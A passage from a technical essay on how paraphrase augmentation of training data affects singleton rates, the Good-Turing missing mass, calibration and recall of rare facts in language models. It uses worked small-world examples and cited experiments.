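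| Policy | Documents | Singleton rate in the augmented corpus | Share of common facts | Share of facts originally seen once | Share of other rare facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Uniform | 50,000 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Targeted | 18,828 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| Common facts only | 26,000 | 0.08 | 0.77 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

The missing mass is 0.22 in every row. Uniform augmentation is the clearest example of how little the augmented count means. It removes every singleton but leaves the relative frequency of every fact unchanged, so a learning algorithm that uses only relative frequencies would produce the same model, with the same hallucination rate.

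Miao and Kearns's bigram models, which predict each word from the one before it, are algorithms of this kind. When they added an extra count for every training example, converting the counts to probabilities cancelled the additions, and miscalibration returned to its starting level. Repetition can affect a neural network in other ways, for example by causing it to store a fact it would otherwise have missed. That may reduce its errors on facts in the corpus, but it provides no information about the 2,207 facts outside the corpus.

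Rewriting only the common facts lowers the singleton rate from 0.22 to 0.08, because the developer now divides the same 2,207 singletons by 26,000 documents. Someone tracking this rate would see a large improvement, although the rewriting only added copies of facts that already appeared about a hundred times each.

Targeted augmentation distorts relative frequencies in a different way. A fact from one original page now appears five times, while a fact from two independent pages appears only twice. The first now looks two and a half times as common, although the original evidence, if anything, favored the second. A model that follows these frequencies moves away from the source distribution, and the added miscalibration weakens the lower bound.

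But a weaker lower bound doesn't by itself mean fewer hallucinations. A model could follow the distorted frequencies among the facts it has seen and still assign a probability of 0.22 to unseen statements. It would be badly miscalibrated and would hallucinate as often as before. The hallucination rate can fall below the minimum for a calibrated model only if probability moves from unseen statements to seen ones.

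Miao and Kearns chose the examples they repeated at random. They hypothesize that repeating only singletons would reduce hallucination more, because these facts appear just once in the training text and the model gives them low confidence, in a range where it barely separates true statements from plausible false ones. Random repetition would waste repetitions on facts the model has already learned well. They leave testing this hypothesis to future work.

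Their reasoning is plausible for errors of recall, as when a model has read a birthday once and gets it wrong. It applies less well to the errors the bound requires, which concern facts the model never read. If targeted repetition also reduces those errors, it does so by making the model favour what it has read, and random repetition can do that too.

### When the rewriting model adds facts

So far we have assumed that the rewrites get information about the world only from the developer's documents. But the developer normally uses a language model for rewriting, and that model was trained on other documents. When asked to paraphrase a short profile of a stranger, it might add a birthday that the profile leaves out. If the birthday is correct and appears nowhere in the 10,000 documents, the augmented corpus contains a new fact.

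If the rewrites add facts that were missing from the original documents, the developer's procedure is no longer an algorithm that acts only on those documents, and the inference from Corollary 1 fails. The proof requires every unseen statement to be equally likely to be true given everything that influenced the model, which now includes information from outside the documents. Hallucination can then actually fall. For example, if the rewrites add 500 of the 2,207 missing facts, the missing mass drops from 0.22 to 0.17, and a calibrated model can hallucinate correspondingly less.

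For a model that looks up documents when it answers, Das and Srivastava suggest treating the model and the lookup as one system. Its observed facts are those in the training data and those available for lookup. The same idea should work for rewriting. If the rewriting model was trained on another 10,000 independent documents and passed on every fact in them, the combined system would cover 20,000 documents. About 812 rare facts would still be missing, and the missing mass would be 0.08. The bound would apply again, with singletons counted over all 20,000 documents. The developer rarely knows what the rewriting model was trained on, so they usually can't do this count.

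The gain is probably small for the facts that matter most here. A language model tends to learn facts that appear in many documents. If it adds the year Peter I died to a passage about the founding of Saint Petersburg, that fact is almost certainly in the corpus already. The missing facts are mostly rare, and the rewriting model's own training data probably contained them once or not at all. When the model generates facts of this kind, it may make them up, which adds falsehoods to the corpus without reducing the missing mass.

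Fine-tuning raises the same issue even without any rewriting. An existing model, like the one Yandex first trained on its paraphrases, already contains facts from its earlier training, so singletons have to be counted across the documents from that training as well.

### When the corpus implies facts it doesn't state

Suppose one page says that two sisters are twins, and another gives the birthday of one of them. Neither page states the other sister's birthday, but a reader can work it out. A rewriting model given both pages could include that birthday in its text, and a model trained on that text could then learn it.

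The developer's procedure is still an algorithm acting on the original documents, so the composite argument holds. But the regularity assumption fails, because one unseen statement is now almost certainly true while the average unseen statement has about a 1 in 4,500 chance of being true. Kalai and Vempala's version for irregular facts multiplies the correction term by $r$, the ratio of the highest chance to the average one. In the small world, with a 10% chance of failure, the term would grow from 0.018 to about 80, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

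Hallucination may not have fallen by much, because the ratio $r$ depends on the single most predictable statement, and the twin's birthday makes up only 0.0001 of the source. The size of the fall depends on how much of the missing mass a reader could work out.

Uzunoglu and colleagues offer a better way to describe this. They divide the unseen statements into a frontier, where the training data make each statement reasonably likely without settling it, and a remainder of arbitrary statements that keep the original assumptions. Let $\gamma$ be the average chance of truth among the frontier statements that a model makes, weighted by how often it makes them. Then the expected ratio of true to false statements on the frontier is

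$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 1/2$, the model makes one discovery for every frontier hallucination. Suppose half the missing mass in the small world lies on the frontier and $\gamma$ is 0.8. A model calibrated separately on the two groups would give each group a probability of 0.11. About 2% of its statements would be wrong guesses on the frontier and 11% would be arbitrary hallucinations, for a total of 13% instead of 22%. It would still produce new statements about as often as before, but more of them would be true.

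Evidence suggests that unseen facts in some real domains follow patterns that models can learn. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties, and changes to DNA sequences that produce given regulatory activity. They counted only exact matches to results that appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Models trained on data with more singletons made more such discoveries. If the unseen facts had been arbitrary, as strangers' birthdays are, the models would have found almost none.

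These facts can be inferred from the original documents without paraphrasing. Paraphrasing might help a model use the evidence there if the rewrites state conclusions or combine pages that the model would otherwise read separately. Each rewrite in Yandex's published example starts from a single passage, so it couldn't combine the two pages about the twins.

### When users ask only about facts in the corpus

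Theorem 2 assumes that the questions a model faces come from the same distribution as the prompts in its training data. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic, and say that errors may be even more common when the assumption fails. If users of a model trained in the small world asked only about rare facts, each equally often, 37% of their questions would concern facts that the training documents never stated, up from 22%.

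But questions can also shift toward facts in the training data. A company might train a model on its own handbook for employees who ask only about what the handbook contains. None of their questions concerns an unseen fact, so the missing mass under the new distribution of questions is zero. The memorizing algorithm from Theorem 2 would answer every question correctly or abstain, so hallucination can fall to zero even if every fact in the handbook appears exactly once.

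Paraphrasing can help most in this case, because all the remaining errors are failures to learn or recall something the model has read. But it doesn't make the model more reliable in general. If one question in twenty is about something the handbook omits, and the model answers all of those by guessing at arbitrary facts, nearly 5% of its answers will be wrong, however many times the developer rewrote the handbook.

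## Counting singletons in an augmented corpus

Corollary 1 requires the singleton rate of the original documents, but a developer may have kept only the augmented corpus. To get the right rate from it, they have to count original documents instead of texts. A fact is then a singleton if every text that states it descends from the same original document, whether there is one such text or fifty. The developer can do this in five steps:

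1. Give each original document an identifier, and copy it to every rewrite of that document.
2. Extract the facts that each text states.
3. Merge the different wordings of each fact.
4. Count how many different identifiers each fact has.
5. Divide the number of facts that have exactly one identifier by the number of original documents.

After targeted rewriting, the small world has 18,828 texts but still 10,000 identifiers. The five texts about each former singleton share one identifier, so the procedure finds 2,207 singletons and a rate of 0.22, the same as before the rewriting.

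### Errors at each step

Recording the identifiers takes almost no effort if the developer does it during rewriting. They become ambiguous when a rewriting model combines several documents. If a text made from two pages gets both identifiers, a fact stated on only one page will seem to have two sources, and the singleton count will be too low. A fact that the rewriting model adds from memory gets the identifier of a document that never stated it, so it can be wrongly counted as a singleton.

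Extraction is less reliable. *From Data Fusion to Knowledge Fusion* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) describes a Google system that collected 1.6 billion different statements from over a billion web pages, such as that Tom Cruise was born on 3 July 1962. For each statement the system stored the address of the page, which is the kind of record step 4 needs. Its twelve extraction programs, run in 2013, ranged in accuracy from 0.09 to 0.78. Current language models presumably do better, but even a few errors matter here, because mistakes rarely repeat and so tend to look like facts with a single source. If an extractor misread 5% of the documents in the small world, and produced a different false fact each time, the singleton rate would rise from 0.22 to 0.27.

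The usual way to clean up such errors could distort the count. *Machine Knowledge* (2020), a survey of how to build large databases of facts, reports that only about 10% of the statements in one Google collection were initially correct. Google then trained a classifier to accept or reject each statement, based partly on how many pages it came from. This makes sense for someone who wants reliable facts, but it probably also removes many true singletons.

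Merging errors can raise or lower the singleton count. If the software doesn't connect "the new mayor" with the mayor's name, it counts a fact that appears in two documents as two singletons. If it confuses two people who share a name, it can count two singletons as one fact with two sources.

The division in step 5 assumes, like Corollary 1, that each document states one fact. If documents state several, the leave-one-out argument still works, but the result is the expected number of new facts in the next document, which can exceed 1. To get a share, the developer would instead divide by the number of distinct facts in each document, summed over all documents.

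*Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) points out that, even with a perfect count, no method can estimate the missing mass to within a small percentage of its own size for every possible source. Corollary 1 needs only a small absolute error, so this is a problem only when the missing mass is tiny.

### Two worlds with the same corpus

A developer who has lost the identifiers and doesn't remember how the rewriting was done can't determine the missing mass from the text alone. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 differently worded texts that give the birthdays of 1,987 people, an average of about five per person. At least two histories could have produced this corpus.

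In one, the source covers 2,000 people, all equally likely to come up, and the developer drew 10,000 documents independently. About 13 of those people never came up. In the other, the source covers 100 million people. The developer drew only 1,987 documents, each about a different person, and a language model produced the other 8,013 texts by rewriting those documents, some more often than others.

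| | Source covers 2,000 people | Source covers 100 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Original documents | 10,000 | 1,987 |
| Rewrites | 0 | 8,013 |
| Singleton rate, counting texts | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Singleton rate, counting original documents | 0.007 | 1.00 |
| Missing mass | 0.007 | over 0.9999 |

The texts could be the same word for word in both worlds. Any formula that uses only the texts must then give the same answer in both, and that answer will be wrong by almost 0.5 in at least one of them.

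Das and Srivastava note that many sources can produce the same corpus even without rewriting. This usually has little effect on the accuracy of the Good-Turing estimate, because when the draws are independent, a corpus that makes the estimate badly wrong is unlikely whatever the source. Here, though, the corpus is a typical result of either history.

Real rewrites may share features, such as a style or a mistake, that help a developer group them. A developer who knows the exact rewriting policy can also sometimes do without the identifiers. If the developer of the small world knows that every singleton document got four rewrites and no other document got any, they can count the facts that appear in exactly five texts. This gives 2,225 instead of 2,207, because 18 other facts happened to appear in five original documents. But the method fails if the rewriting model sometimes drops the fact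 it should restate.

### Dependent samples in statistics and ecology

A related problem arises in dependent sequences, where the constant bias that *Just Wing It* found can be very large. In one example, a process repeats its last value with probability $1-p$ at each step, and otherwise draws uniformly from a very large set. If $p$ is small, a value rarely appears exactly once, because a copy usually follows it. The Good-Turing estimate then averages at most $p$, while the true missing mass averages at least 3/4.

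The proposed repair, WingIt (Windowed Good-Turing), changes the leave-one-out argument by ignoring everything fewer than $\tau$ positions from each observation. It then checks whether the observation's value occurs anywhere in the rest of the sequence. The estimate is the share of observations whose value does not. With $\tau = 1$, this is the ordinary Good-Turing estimate. If the window is long enough that observations outside it are nearly independent of the one at its center, the mean squared error is at most a constant times $\tau/n$. A sequence with a long memory therefore provides only as much information as far fewer than $n$ independent observations.

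Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj tested this on a simulated sequence with $p = 0.5$. The ordinary estimate and the estimate with a window of 4 each had a constant bias, however long the sequence was. With a window of 8, the error shrank as the sequence grew. On the words of *A Tale of Two Cities*, all the windows they tried gave similar errors, so dependence between neighbouring words seems to cause much less error there.

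Leaving out a window of neighbours doesn't work in a shuffled training corpus, where a document's rewrites can be anywhere. With identifiers, the developer can instead leave out the document's whole family (the original and all its rewrites), but must then average over families rather than texts. After targeted rewriting in the small world, 11,035 of the 18,828 texts state a fact that no other family contains, so an average over texts would give 0.59. WingIt can average over all observations because each one individually follows the distribution of interest. Targeted rewriting breaks that condition by adding texts about rare facts only. Taking one text from each family gives 0.22 again.

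Ecologists have long counted this way, dividing a survey into sampling units, such as traps or plots, and recording only whether each species was present in each unit. The counterpart of a singleton is a species found in exactly one unit, so a herd of forty wildebeest in one plot counts once. Anne Chao and colleagues extended Turing's work on the completeness of a sample to such records, according to *Distance-decay reveals contrasting effects of land-use types on arthropod community homogenisation*. *Inventory statistics meet big data* explains that researchers can always convert counts of individuals in each unit to presence or absence, but generally can't recover the counts from presence or absence. The conversion to presence or absence requires separate counts for each unit, but an augmented corpus without identifiers has only the pooled total.

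Someone still has to decide what counts as one unit. *Five times over*, a study of land snails in Southeast Asia, treated samples from the inner and outer sections of the same cave as one. A developer similarly has to decide whether to count two articles by the same reporter, or two pages of one website, as one unit.

The type of count matters most when there are few units. *A Comparative Study of Enumeration Techniques for Free-Roaming Dogs in Rural Baramati* gives estimates of one dog population in India from both kinds of data. After two counting sessions, the estimate from individual dogs was 349 and the estimate from presence or absence was 220. After seven sessions they were 392 and 375.

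### Copies and deduplication

Web corpora contain herds even if nobody paraphrases anything, because newspapers reprint agency stories and websites mirror each other. A fact with one origin can therefore appear on many pages. Kalai and Vempala expect few singletons among references because references are listed in many places, such as authors' CVs and publication indexes, but these listings may often be copies of a single record.

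Copies should count separately if the developer takes the next document to be another random page from the same web. The copies are then part of the source distribution, because a widely mirrored fact is more likely to appear on that page. If the next document is instead a new report about the world, forty reprints of one story should count as one observation.

Suppose the developer of the small world cares about new reports, and 1,100 of the singleton documents each have a mirror in the corpus. Counting texts gives 1,107 singletons among 11,100 documents, a rate of 0.10, although the missing mass is still 0.22. Deduplication removes the mirrors and restores the rate to 0.22.

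However, deduplication software generally compares wording and doesn't track where documents came from. Two people who independently write down a stranger's birthday may produce almost identical sentences. If the software removes one of the two documents for half of the 1,104 facts that appear twice, 552 more facts become singletons and the rate rises to 0.29. So deduplication can correct or spoil the estimate, apart from any effect on training, and the cleaned corpus doesn't show which it did. The developer needs a log of the removed documents and their origins. They can then discount the copies, much as some methods that Dong and colleagues review give less weight to a database that copies from another.

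### Counting facts in open corpora

When developers publish their training text, researchers who count facts in it usually start from a list of questions. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used entity linking, in which software matches names in a text to entries in a database. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. To find out how often the text states that Dante was born in Florence, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

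Kandpal and colleagues also checked 300 of the matching documents by hand. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. A fact with a count of three could therefore easily be a singleton. Kandpal and colleagues dropped questions with a count of zero as probable linking errors, and *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same practice. This is reasonable for studying how accuracy rises with frequency, but counting singletons requires telling counts of zero, one and two apart.

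Searching for strings of words is simpler but tends to be less accurate. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan et al., 2025) presents an index of English Wikipedia that also resolves indirect mentions, such as "the team" for the Buffalo Bills. At least 97% of the index's results were correct, however many passages were retrieved for each entity. The figure fell to 84% for a search on exact names. It fell to 27% for a search that accepted any known alias and ignored capital letters, since "Buffalo" can be a city, an animal or a football team.

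The better method takes a lot of compute. Annotating Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end GPUs, and Wikipedia is only about 0.09% of the training text of the open model OLMo-2. At the same speed, annotating the whole training corpus would take about 15 years on that hardware.

Published shares of rare items are often shares of entities, not facts. In NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, more than 20,000 of about 60,000 entities appear only once, according to *KALA* (2022). These are about a third of the entities but can't be much more than a sixth of the mentions, because CNN alone appears about 20,000 times and every other entity appears at least twice. Neither share can be used in Corollary 1, since a document about a famous person can also state a fact found nowhere else. Databases are a poor substitute for counting the corpus. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*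 (2025) finds a correlation of only 0.29 between the log counts of entities in Dolma, an open training corpus, and in the database Wikidata.

A developer with a searchable corpus can estimate the singleton rate with less work than listing every fact. Following the leave-one-out argument, the developer can pick 1,000 original documents at random, identify the fact in each, and search for another source that states it. The estimate is the share of documents for which the search finds no other source. In the small world, it would be within 0.03 of the true rate about 95% of the time, provided that the search recognises every wording of a fact.

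Outsiders can't count singletons in a closed corpus. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-3's training data, so Kandpal and colleagues scaled up counts from a smaller open corpus, and put the results in an appendix because the counts were uncertain. Scaling doesn't work for singletons, because a fact that appears once in the small corpus gets a count above one, and a fact missing from it stays at zero.

Open corpora resemble each other. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each corpus, the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97 between corpora. But most of those questions concern facts that appear in 100 to 100,000 documents. Chance largely determines which rare facts appear exactly once, and the singleton rate also depends on the size of the corpus and how the developer cleaned it.

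A developer could publish the singleton rate for each kind of fact, along with the number of original documents, and keep the text private. Outsiders would have to trust those numbers. Releasing the augmented corpus without identifiers wouldn't let them check the numbers, because the developers in both birthday worlds would release the same 10,000 texts.

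## What paraphrasing does for recall of rare facts

A developer can estimate how much of the source a corpus misses by counting original documents, but the count doesn't predict how well a model will recall what the corpus does state. The memorizing algorithm behind Theorem 2 recalls every fact after reading it once. Real networks often can't, but paraphrasing can help.

To recall a fact, a model has to store the text that states it, retrieve the fact when a question uses different words, and retain it while training on other documents. A wrong answer looks the same whichever step failed. Researchers have therefore studied these steps with invented facts, so that they know exactly what the model has read and in which words.

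### Storing the words but not the fact

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people and trained small language models from scratch on their biographies. Each biography has one sentence for each of the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. Apart from the city of work, which depends on the employer, these details are random and independent, so they are arbitrary facts in the sense of the theorems. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on questions about the other half, for whom the models had been trained only on the biographies.

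When each person had only one biography, the model stored the text almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each detail correctly more than 99% of the time. Yet it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, because the birth date always came directly after the name. More repetition and a larger network didn't help. A model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes over the same biographies.

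Varying the text made a large difference:

| Pretraining text for each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One biography | 9.7% |
| Five biographies in different words, with the details in the same order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five biographies in different words and different orders | 96.6% |

All five biographies of a person come from a single record, so every fact in every row of the table is a singleton when counted by source. Even when each person had only one biography, the model read it hundreds of times. The improvement therefore comes from the variety of the text rather than from additional evidence or repetition alone.

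Allen-Zhu and Li then trained a simple classifier to predict a person's details from the network's internal state at several points in a biography. In the model trained on single biographies, the classifier could predict the employer only 2% of the time until the word just before the employer appeared, when its accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had apparently tied the employer to the preceding sentences, as if it had learned that whoever was born on 2 October 1996 in Princeton and went to MIT works at Meta. A question that gives only the person's name lacks those cues. In the model trained on varied and shuffled biographies, the classifier could predict all six details before the text had given any of them. When the order of the sentences changes, the name is the only cue that always works, so the model learns to attach the details to the name.

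Rewriting some facts can also improve recall of others. The researchers added another 100,000 people, each with five varied biographies, and fine-tuned only on questions about these new people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. (The starting figure is lower than 9.7% because the sentences in these single biographies came in random order.) The model had evidently learned from the new biographies how to store this kind of information. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead didn't have this effect. A developer might therefore improve recall of singletons by rewriting other documents that state similar facts in a similar form.

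The baseline in these experiments is unusually bad. Ordinary web text already varies in wording and order, and a model trained on it has seen many well-known people described in different ways. Paraphrasing will therefore probably help less in practice than the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% suggests.

### Forgetting between encounters

The biography models were trained on each fact hundreds of times, so we can't infer from their results what happens to a fact that appears only once. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the training of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, from several intermediate stages. They inserted passages about fictional subjects, such as a government of Mars, into the ordinary training text. They trained the model on each passage either once, ten times in identical form, or ten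 times in different words, with repetitions 100 training steps apart. They then continued training on ordinary text.

After every step, the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the right words in a set of test sentences. Some of these repeated a sentence from the passage, some paraphrased one, and others required the model to combine several. The probability rose immediately after each encounter with the passage, then fell. Identical copies raised it more than paraphrases did, even on the paraphrased test sentences, but the model also forgot them faster. About a thousand steps after the last encounter, the probability was similar whether the model had seen identical copies or paraphrases. But after seeing paraphrases, the model did almost as well on reworded test sentences as on the original wording.

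To describe the forgetting, let $R(t)$ be the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak. The measurements roughly follow

$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a\,\log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

so the model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. For paraphrased test sentences early in pretraining, $a$ was 0.24 after identical copies and 0.20 after paraphrases. Late in pretraining it was 0.21 for both. On the test sentences that required combining information, the order had even reversed by then, with 0.16 for copies and 0.19 for paraphrases. The evidence that varied wording slows forgetting is therefore fairly weak, at least for models that have already had a lot of training.

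The number and spacing of encounters may matter more. If we extend the fitted line, the gain from an encounter eventually falls to zero. Chang and colleagues infer that if a fact's encounters are further apart than the time this takes, the fact can never become probable enough for the model to state it, however long training lasts. They call this limit a learnability threshold and suggest that it explains why models fail on rare facts. In a single pass over the corpus, the model encounters a singleton only once. Ten rewrites spread through the corpus would add ten encounters, as would ten identical copies.

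The threshold is an extrapolation, and the experiment measured probabilities without asking the model any questions. Chang and colleagues expect the real threshold to differ between kinds of fact. It also depends on the training setup. The estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter when they cut the number of text sequences per step from 2,048 to 128. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each encounter than the 1-billion-parameter model, but longer pretraining didn't increase the gain.

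### Results in large models

Yandex tested the idea on encyclopedia pages that it knew contained the answers to an internal benchmark. It briefly trained an existing model further on different versions of these pages. Since every version came from the same pages, the differences in results can't come from choosing better sources.

| Additional training text | Benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated | 59.5% |
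| Question-and-answer pairs | 59.6% |
| Rewrites | 61.8% |
| Original pages and questions | 62.7% |
| Original pages and rewrites | 64.1% |
| Original pages, questions and rewrites | 66.4% |

The best mixture beat repetition by 6.9 percentage points, and the original pages were still useful alongside the rewrites. Models trained on rewritten medical articles also scored substantially higher than models trained on the originals, although the result depended on which model did the rewriting.

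Simple changes to the text did less well. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that shuffling sentences or translating them into French might be enough, and in their experiments French translations alone raised accuracy to about 40%. Yandex also tried mechanical changes, but for its factual data it kept only contextual rewrites, style changes and question-and-answer pairs. Several other methods stopped helping when Yandex combined them or tested them at a larger scale, probably because web text already has the variety that shuffling adds to template sentences.

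The first version of Yandex's augmentation added about 6 points on HardMultiQA, Yandex's harder factual benchmark, in a short run where rewritten text made up 5–10% of the additional training. The expected gains did not appear in longer runs with a much larger corpus, and scores there were sometimes lower than in the short runs. Yandex attributes this to dilution, which fits the forgetting experiments well, because the model has longer to forget a diluted fact between encounters. After Yandex extended the rewriting to its wider collection of web pages, the gain was about 3 points in a short run and about 5 in a longer run that combined all the corpus improvements.

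We can't credit all 5 points to rewriting, because Yandex had also collected more pages. When it searched the web for pages that would help answer its benchmark questions, it found that 41% of the most useful ones had never entered its collection and that its own filters had discarded another 24%. Adding such pages differs from rewriting because new original documents can reduce the missing mass, although a missing page doesn't prove that a fact is missing, since another page may state it. Yandex attributes the final model's gains on factual questions mainly to augmentation together with better collection and filtering.

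The Kimi team at Moonshot AI also rewrote text instead of repeating it when training the trillion-parameter model described in *Kimi K2* (2025). The team asked for varied styles and perspectives, and checked that each rewrite kept the meaning of its source. According to a set of online notes, *kimi K2*, training on the same text several times led to 23.8% correct answers on SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of short factual questions, and training on ten rephrased versions led to 28.9%.

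Some of this gain may come from avoiding the harm that repeated text can do. A model that has seen the same page too often may recite it instead of answering the question (*How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance*, 2025). *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) summarizes earlier research which found that ordinary models can read the same data about four times with little loss compared with new data, but do worse with more repetition. It also concludes that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, overfit more to repeated data. Kimi K2 and Yandex's model are both of this type, so repeated text may be an especially weak baseline for them.

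Higher scores on factual questions can also come from practice with the question-and-answer format. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024) reports a gain of about 2% on specialized knowledge tasks when question-and-answer versions of web text were added to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. But it attributes part of the advantage of such data to the model learning that format. Each result also comes from a single training run.

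Practice of this kind can also make retrieval worse. Yandex once trained a model on answers from its search system, which routinely added birth dates to answers about a person's age. The resulting model correctly answered that the poet Lermontov died at 26. But when the prompt contained an example that gave Pushkin's birth year, it answered the same question with "1814", the year Lermontov was born. The model had stored both facts but retrieved the wrong one. After Yandex rewrote the training answers in varied styles and contexts, the problem disappeared in the examples it tested.

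None of these large-scale experiments isolates facts that had only one original document. For the encyclopedia part of its simpler benchmark, Yandex chose articles that often appear in search results and avoided giving obscure facts too much weight, so many of the answers must appear on many pages. The invented biographies therefore remain the clearest evidence about facts seen once. The results from Yandex and Kimi suggest that large models also benefit from paraphrasing, but much less.

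### Capacity and dilution

A network has limited space for facts. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated this space by calculating how many bits a model must have stored to predict the biographies of their invented people as well as it does. Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and those trained on each fact 100 times stored about 1 bit. Each person's details, excluding the name, take up about 48 bits. A model with 100 million parameters could therefore store the names and details of just under four million people after 1,000 exposures to each, and about half as many after 100.

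Forty versions of a biography don't take up forty times as much space in a model as one. Models trained on 40 biographies of each person, all written by a language model, still stored nearly 2 bits per parameter. They lost a little capacity to irrelevant details that the rewriting model had added. Storage was also slightly below the best result when a model was trained 1,000 times on a single biography of each person, because it used some of its capacity to memorize the sentences.

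So the rewrites themselves take up little space, but the facts they help the model learn would have to displace others in a network that is already full. Capacity may not be the main constraint for current models. The researchers estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters can store more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks, if it sees each fact often enough. Mixture-of-experts models with 32 experts lost only a factor of 1.3 in capacity.

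The surrounding text had a much larger effect. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk text so that only one token in eight was useful. Capacity fell by a factor of 20 for facts seen 100 times in training, 3 for facts seen 300 times, and 1.3 for facts seen 1,000 times. The loss was therefore greatest for rare facts, even though they appeared as often as before. Putting a special marker in front of every useful text reduced the 20-fold loss to a twofold one, presumably because the model learned which text was worth storing. A domain name at the start of each page could serve the same purpose.

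A singleton with ten rewrites, each read once, still falls far short of the 100 encounters in these experiments. If the results from small models carried over unchanged to large ones, ten rewrites would achieve little. The gains at Yandex and Kimi suggest that large models need fewer encounters, which would fit the larger gain per encounter in the bigger OLMo model. But these results don't show how many rewrites are needed.

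Rewriting some documents also changes how often the model trains on facts the developer did not rewrite. Suppose the developer in the small world has enough compute to train on 100,000 documents, counting repeats, whatever the corpus contains. Without rewriting, the model trains on each of the 10,000 documents ten times. The next table compares this with the earlier uniform and targeted policies, assuming four rewrites per chosen document and texts of equal length.

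| Policy | Encounters with a fact originally seen once | Encounters with a fact originally seen twice | Encounters with a common fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Uniform | 10 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Targeted | 27 | 11 | 531 |

Under the uniform policy, the model sees every fact as often as before but in more wordings, so any improvement in recall must come from the variety. Targeted rewriting gives the model more encounters with the singletons, in more wordings, but fewer encounters with everything else. A common fact that comes up 531 times is probably safe, but the facts originally seen twice fall from 20 encounters to 11 and get no new wordings. The developer might therefore gain recall of the singletons and lose recall of some of the facts seen twice. A larger training budget would avoid the loss, as would rewriting every fact that has only a few original documents.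 The experiments with invented biographies give some reason to hope that rewriting one group of facts also helps with similar ones, but the models in those experiments had far more encounters with each fact.

### How far errors can fall

An improvement in recall doesn't necessarily reduce the hallucination rate by the same amount, because a model that doesn't answer correctly may either give a wrong answer or abstain. None of these studies reports wrong answers and abstentions separately. In the biography experiments, every question in the fine-tuning data came with an answer, so the model wasn't taught to abstain, and nearly all of its failures were presumably wrong answers. Chang and colleagues measured only probabilities. Yandex points out that HardMultiQA can be used to score abstentions separately from errors, but it reports its augmentation results as single scores.

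The SimpleQA results have the same gap. The public description of the model, *Kimi K2 Base*, lists 31.0% correct answers but not how many of the remaining 69% were wrong answers rather than abstentions. Rephrasing raised the share of correct answers from 23.8% to 28.9%, but we don't know how the share of wrong answers changed. If the model never abstained, it fell from 76.2% to 71.1%. If the model abstained on many questions before rephrasing and on fewer afterward, the share of wrong answers could have risen too.

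Suppose that a model in the small world never abstains, knows all the common facts, and almost always guesses wrong about unseen facts. Suppose also that questions follow the source distribution, so that 38% of them are about rare facts that appear in the corpus. If the model answers these as badly as the one trained on single biographies, it gets about 56% of all questions wrong, 34% because of poor recall and 22% because the answers were never in the corpus. If paraphrasing raises its accuracy on these rare facts to 96.6%, recall errors fall to about 1% of all questions. The total falls to about 23%, of which 22 points are still the missing mass.

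## What repetition does to calibration

Training on rewritten text improves recall, but it might also change how often a model generates claims that are not in its training documents. That would change the model's calibration and therefore the hallucination rate that the bounds allow. The size of the change depends on which distribution we measure calibration against.

### The reference distribution

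Developers train base models to minimize cross-entropy, which is the average log-loss on the training text. Let $q(y)$ be the share of training texts that state the fact $y$. If we ignore wording, the average loss is

$$\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{1}{g(y)} \;=\; H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,g).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the model, and the second term, the KL divergence, is zero only if $g$ equals $q$. Training therefore pushes the model toward $q$, the distribution of the text it trains on. Kalai and Vempala instead measure calibration against naturally occurring language, ideally the distribution $p$ that the training documents came from. If every training text is a fresh draw from $p$, a model that keeps predicting the next text well has to approximate $p$, but a paraphrase of a document already in the training data is not a fresh draw.

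Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ should be small after pretraining, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would lower its loss. For a model trained on rewritten text, that argument limits the gap to $q$. Let $A$ be the set of statements whose model probability is above the threshold. Then

$$\underbrace{|g(A)-p(A)|}_{\delta} \;\le\; |g(A)-q(A)| \;+\; |q(A)-p(A)|.$$

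Training can shrink the first term on the right but does not affect the second. If $A$ contains exactly the facts in the small world's corpus, $q(A)$ is 1 and $p(A)$ is 0.78, so the second term is 0.22 no matter how many rewrites the developer adds.

The same difference between $q$ and $p$ exists for the original 10,000 documents, yet base models are often calibrated, probably because developers train them on most text only once. In a single pass over the originals in random order, 3,833 documents state a fact that is new to the model, and even near the end of the pass about 22% of documents do. A model that gave unseen statements almost no probability would incur a high loss on these documents throughout training.

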